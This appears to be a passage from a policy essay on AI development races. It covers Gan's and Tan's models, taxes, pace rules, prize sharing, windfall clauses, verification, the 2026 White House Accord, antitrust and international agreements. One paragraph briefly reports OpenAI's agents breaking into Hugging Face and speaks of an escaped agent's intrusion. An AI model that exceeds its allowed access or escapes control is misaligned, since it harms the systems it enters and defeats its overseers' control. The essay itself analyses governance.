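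A Pigouvian tax of 10 charges each developer for all the harm it does to outsiders, but a developer that rushes is still 8 better off, so both rush. Each then expects 45 − 10 = 35 instead of 45, and outsiders suffer 20 of harm, although the prize is no larger. The tax leaves out the contest effect, which is the 18 that each developer tries to take from the other. A tax above 18 would stop them, but to set it the government would have to know the value of the prize as well as the harm. The racing labs in Gan's model behave the same way. Even if each counted all the danger its own research adds, the chance of catastrophe would still be 33%.

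Governments can instead act on the contest itself, by slowing every competitor at once or by making it less valuable to finish first.

### Slowing alone and slowing together

Gan calculates what happens if only one of three racing labs adopts the pace that all three would choose together. That lab cuts the share of its computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 0.06%. The other two cut theirs only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If a rule binds all three labs to the pace they would choose together, the chance falls to 6%. One lab's restraint therefore achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that the rule does.

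Most of that 27% comes from the danger that the restrained lab no longer adds. If its rivals had kept their old speed, the chance would still have fallen to about 61%. Rivals could also react by speeding up. When one lab drops back, the other two compete more closely, which makes speed more valuable to them. But each also expects to win more often, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. Gan finds that a little restraint by one lab makes the others slow down if the prize is large compared with what the companies are worth without it, and speed up if the prize is small.

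If one company cut the risk by 18 percentage points, its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about 1 in 80 by Gan's formulas. A promise by all three labs to slow down would not hold unless somebody enforced it. At the agreed pace, a lab that got a month ahead would raise its expected payoff by about 2.75%, while its own share of the extra danger would lower that payoff by less than 0.1%.

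A government may end even an enforced rule too early if it worries that a foreign rival will overtake its companies. The full common rule makes the takeoff period 51 months longer. If the rule can delay the labs by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe is 47%. The first year of delay removes 28 percentage points of risk, and the remaining 39 months would remove another 41.

The 47% also depends on what the labs do with the extra year. Gan assumes they devote 5% of their computing power to safety research throughout. Under Gan's risk-ceiling plan, which devotes the same 12-month delay to safety research and includes more of it afterwards, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. If a pace rule doesn't cover how labs use the time, they may waste much of the delay.

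### Sharing the prize

Sharing the prize reduces the gain from rushing. Suppose the losing developer in the opening example receives 20 of the 90 and the winner keeps 70. The difference between winning and losing is then 50, so rushing is worth 0.2 × 50 = 10, which the tax of 10 cancels. Tan recommends this combination for the race between two countries to deploy AGI, with a charge for unsafe deployment to discourage going first and prize sharing to reduce the fear of coming second.

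Tan also works out how large the follower's share has to be for countries to deploy only when the two together expect to gain:

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

As before, π is the probability that AGI is safe, D is each country's loss from a catastrophe, and I is the leader's investment. If D is 100, I is 1 and the chance of failure is 0.2, the share is 20/41, or about 49%.

The formula divides the prize in the same proportions as the costs. The leader invests 1, and each country has an expected loss of 20 from a catastrophe, so the total expected cost of a deployment is 41. The follower bears 20/41 of that cost and receives 20/41 of the prize. Each country then gains from a deployment exactly when the two countries gain in total.

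The table shows how valuable safe AGI must be before a country prefers leading to following. The planner's threshold is 51.25.

| Follower's share of the prize | Value at which leading beats following |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 |
| 40% | 6.25 |
| 45% | 12.5 |
| 49% (20/41) | 51.25 |
| 50% | Never |

Sharing the prize achieves little until the split is almost equal. If eight other countries would also lose 100 each in a catastrophe, the total expected loss rises to 201, and by the same logic the leader would keep only 21/201 of the prize, or about 10%.

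The best-known proposal of this kind is the windfall clause, a promise AI companies would make in advance to donate a large part of any extremely large profits (O'Keefe et al., *The Windfall Clause*, 2020). Tan treats the clause as a way to pay whoever comes second, but a donation to good causes has a much weaker effect on the race, because the loser may still get nothing. If the leader in Tan's example gave 49% of the prize to charity, the point at which leading beats following would rise only from 1.25 to 2.44. To raise it to 51.25, the leader would have to give away almost 98%. A windfall clause meant to slow a race should therefore pay the rivals.

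Companies might agree to a windfall clause. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds one to the early race model of Armstrong and colleagues and finds that companies benefit from joining in a wide range of scenarios, and join more often when the competition is more dangerous.

It is less clear that the winner would share the prize. Tan assumes that the first country to deploy safe AGI dominates all others, so nobody could force it to keep its promise. If both countries think there is a 90% chance that the winner will share, the follower's expected share falls from 49% to 44%, and the threshold drops from 51.25 to 10.25. Competing companies could reduce this doubt by exchanging stock before anyone wins, although antitrust authorities might object to that too.

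### Publishing every advance at once

A lead is valuable only while a developer can keep its discoveries to itself. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab immediately publishes its capability findings, so all labs build on the same knowledge. Extra research by one lab then helps the others just as much, and each lab's chance of winning the prize stays at one in three.

Publication also leads each lab to weigh the whole danger. When labs have separate frontiers, a lab that slows down delays all of its own profits but removes only a third of the danger that a joint delay would remove. If they share a frontier, a lab that does less research delays everyone's progress a little and reduces everyone's danger in the same proportion, so the labs settle on the coordinated pace without a speed limit.

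Gan gives three reasons why real publication would fall short:

- Labs may publish late. A lab that is one month ahead of two level rivals has a 35% chance of the prize instead of 33%, so a short lag brings back only a little of the contest.
- Labs may keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again.
- Foreign rivals can read the published findings, and Gan's model leaves those rivals out.

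The incentive to withhold findings is the most serious of these problems, because every lab would gain by using the others' discoveries and hiding its own. An inspector would have to detect unpublished research, which may be as hard as checking a pace limit. Publication also increases the number of parties that can build a dangerous system, which worsens the unilateralist's curse.

### Reassurance and the final sprint

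Monitoring can be enough when each competitor would wait if it trusted the other to wait. In Tan's example, when safe AGI is worth 10, a country should rush only if it thinks its rival is at least 79% likely to rush. Inspectors therefore only need to bring that estimate well below 79%, which doesn't require proving that the rival has stopped.

If safe AGI is worth 30, a country gains 3 by deploying even when it is certain its rival will wait. Monitoring alone can't remove that gain, so it has to be combined with a penalty or a shared prize.

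Tan expects monitoring to reduce the pressure early in a race. If inspectors confirm that a rival is years from deploying, the leader can take its time over safety. Near the end, the same information can make a country rush to deploy. Suppose safe AGI is worth 30, catastrophe is a loss of 100, and inspectors report that the leading country is about to deploy a system that is 80% likely to be safe. The lagging country expects to lose 20 if it waits. If it deploys its own system first, which is only 70% likely to be safe, it expects 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 100 − 1 = −10. It therefore deploys first, raising the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 30%. It would do the same with any system more than about 62% likely to be safe.

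If the follower were sure of 20/41 of the prize, the lagging country would expect to lose about 8 by waiting and 20 by deploying, so it would wait. The leading country would no longer gain by deploying either. Tan therefore wants to combine verification with prize sharing. Deposits and other penalties also depend on verification, because somebody has to establish that a country has broken the rule.

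### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The heads of Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI joined President Trump on 29 September 2026 to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title refers to AI in general, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

Each company undertakes to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
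2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. A committee of the board, also independent, that reviews what the other layers find.

The companies also plan to meet regularly to agree on safety standards. They say they are "committed to doing this" and suggest that legislation might eventually require the same steps. The accord sets no penalties or pace limits and does not require companies to publish audit results.

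The absence of a speed limit fits the administration's policy. Associated Press' *Trump Says Top Tech Firms Have Signed Accord to 'Self-Police' AI Development* (2026) reports that Trump promised the government would not limit AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, also describes a continuation of self-regulation. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the framework a positive step in many ways but notes that it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

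Gan estimates that the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54% if the accord's audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25% and the rest went to capability. With a common pace rule and the same share for safety, the chance would be 4%. If audits instead made safety research more productive, the labs would race faster in response and lose 26% to 34% of the safety gain.

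The model exaggerates this reaction because it leaves out what labs earn from customers during takeoff. A real company could not give all its computing power to research for long. But it is plausible that a company that feels safer has less reason to hold back. Turning the accord into law would make the audits compulsory, but each company would still choose its own speed.

### The antitrust problem

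If AI companies agreed among themselves to limit the pace of development, they could face antitrust lawsuits, because their customers would wait longer for better models. Safety is a weak defence in American law if the argument is that competition itself causes the danger. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had banned its members from bidding competitively, arguing that such bidding would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument.

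Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust exemption suggests, because several existing legal routes offer some protection. Gan mentions the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, under which courts weigh the benefits of qualifying research ventures and standards against the harm to competition, instead of condemning them automatically. A joint project to test models would fit the law more easily than an agreement to stop improving them.

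Gan suggests treating limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output. A lab that does less capability research has more computing power left to serve customers, so current services could become more plentiful while better ones arrive later. But Gan's model leaves out prices and customer demand, so it can't be used to tell whether customers would be better off. Gan does not claim that an exemption would be harmless, and cites the law firm Crowell & Moring as saying that even the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

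A limit set by Congress would avoid most of this problem, since companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. American law also lets competitors lobby together for such a statute. For now, companies risk lawsuits if they agree on a limit themselves, and the president has promised not to impose one.

### What governments have agreed to

Even a binding American law would leave foreign developers free to continue. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) contains the same text. The declaration is a diplomatic statement of common responsibility, not a treaty.

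After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could be useful even if the two countries keep racing. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, neither company knew for days that it needed to talk to the other. Two governments in that position might mistake an escaped agent's intrusion for a deliberate attack.

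Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said that both countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, that agreement does not appear in any of the written statements released after the talks.

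In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by his office on 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

Disclosure and independent checks could supply some of the information that a pace agreement needs. But a promise to keep control doesn't limit speed, because a government that believes its own developers are careful can make that promise sincerely and still race. In Tan's model, a country that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has extra reason to race.

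Some researchers and campaigners want much stricter terms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 proposal, calls for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. They would also track AI chips and check how owners use them. The paper acknowledges that the political will for this does not yet exist, and that new ways of developing AI could make the limits less effective. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a public campaign, Team Human, that is also demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

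| Initiative | Stage in early December 2026 | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six companies have signed | Set up controls and audits, without penalties |
| US–China dialogue | The US announced it in September | Talk; no known limit on development |
| Paris Declaration | Governments published it in November | Nothing enforceable |
| Manchester Compact | Britain plans to seek it in 2027 | Nothing yet |
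| Treaty against premature superintelligence | Researchers have drafted terms | Nothing unless governments adopt it; then limits on training and research, with inspections |

### Cheating and countries outside the agreement

A secret lead is most tempting when everyone else is obeying the rule. With Gan's baseline figures, a lab that secretly gets six months ahead of two level rivals raises its chance of the prize from 33% to 44% and its expected value by about 16%. If inspectors catch half of such cases and a lab that is caught keeps its lead, deterrence requires a penalty above 32% of the lab's expected value. If they catch 90%, a penalty of 18% is enough. Better inspections therefore allow smaller penalties, which helps because governments may not be willing to impose large ones.

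*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can limit how companies develop and deploy advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Limits on computing power are easier to verify than limits on algorithms, because inspectors can count chips and visit data centres, while a better algorithm may leave no visible trace. A fixed limit on computing power would become looser as algorithms improved, so a treaty would need some way to tighten it.

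Gan's formulas can also show what happens when some competitors refuse to join. If every lab outside the agreement keeps its old speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 61% when one lab adopts the coordinated pace, to about 40% when two do, and to 6% when all three do. The last lab to join removes 34 percentage points of risk, far more than the first, so it can demand the most in return. Countries might behave similarly, and a coalition might have to offer the last holdout a generous share of the benefits or threaten to cut off its supply of chips.

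An agreement that some countries haven't joined can still reduce the danger, especially if those countries are far behind. But the members can slow down only until the others catch up.

### Concentration of power

A common pace rule keeps competitors in the same relative positions, which favors whoever is ahead when the rule begins, and a newcomer would have to catch up under the same limit. An international coalition would have still more power, because it could decide who may train advanced AI anywhere. Its members might use inspections to learn foreign secrets, or keep their authority after the danger has passed.

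The race could also concentrate power. If Tan is right that the first country to control AGI would dominate all others, the race would end with a single country that nobody can check, while an agreement would leave a small group of countries watching one another. That makes an agreement look better, but it does not justify a badly designed one. An agreement could set limits that expire unless governments renew them, apply only to the largest developers, and are checked by inspectors from countries with no leading AI company. Prize sharing would also help, since it gives countries that are behind a claim on the benefits.

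### What delay costs people alive now

If AI is delayed, some people will die before it can help them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery and examines this harm to people now alive. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to move quickly until the capability exists, then pause briefly before full deployment. He warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

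The best time to pause depends partly on when safety research is most productive. If researchers learn most from the dangerous system itself, an early pause wastes time. In Gan's model, a year of safety research adds the same amount of knowledge whenever it is done, so an early pause can be just as informative as a later one. Nobody has measured which assumption is closer to the truth.

Bostrom puts life expectancy after a successful launch at about 1,400 years, which we can use to compare Gan's two outcomes. If the labs race, people have a 25% chance of surviving, for an average of 350 more years. The common rule takes 51 months longer, during which about 3% of people would die at current death rates. The rest would have a 94% chance of surviving, so the average, including those who die during the delay, is about 1,270 years. Even someone who ignores future generations should prefer the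 common rule if Gan's risk figures are right.

If the danger is much smaller, a long delay may not be justified. A delay of 51 months is worthwhile for the average person only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least about 3 percentage points, so someone who thinks racing carries a 1% risk should reject it on these grounds. If the risk is 5%, the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the delay is worthwhile only if it removes more than half of that risk.

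The harm from delay also varies with age. A healthy young person with a 0.1% chance of dying each year would accept the 51-month delay if it reduced the risk by about half a percentage point. An old person with a 6% chance of dying each year would want a reduction of more than 20 points.
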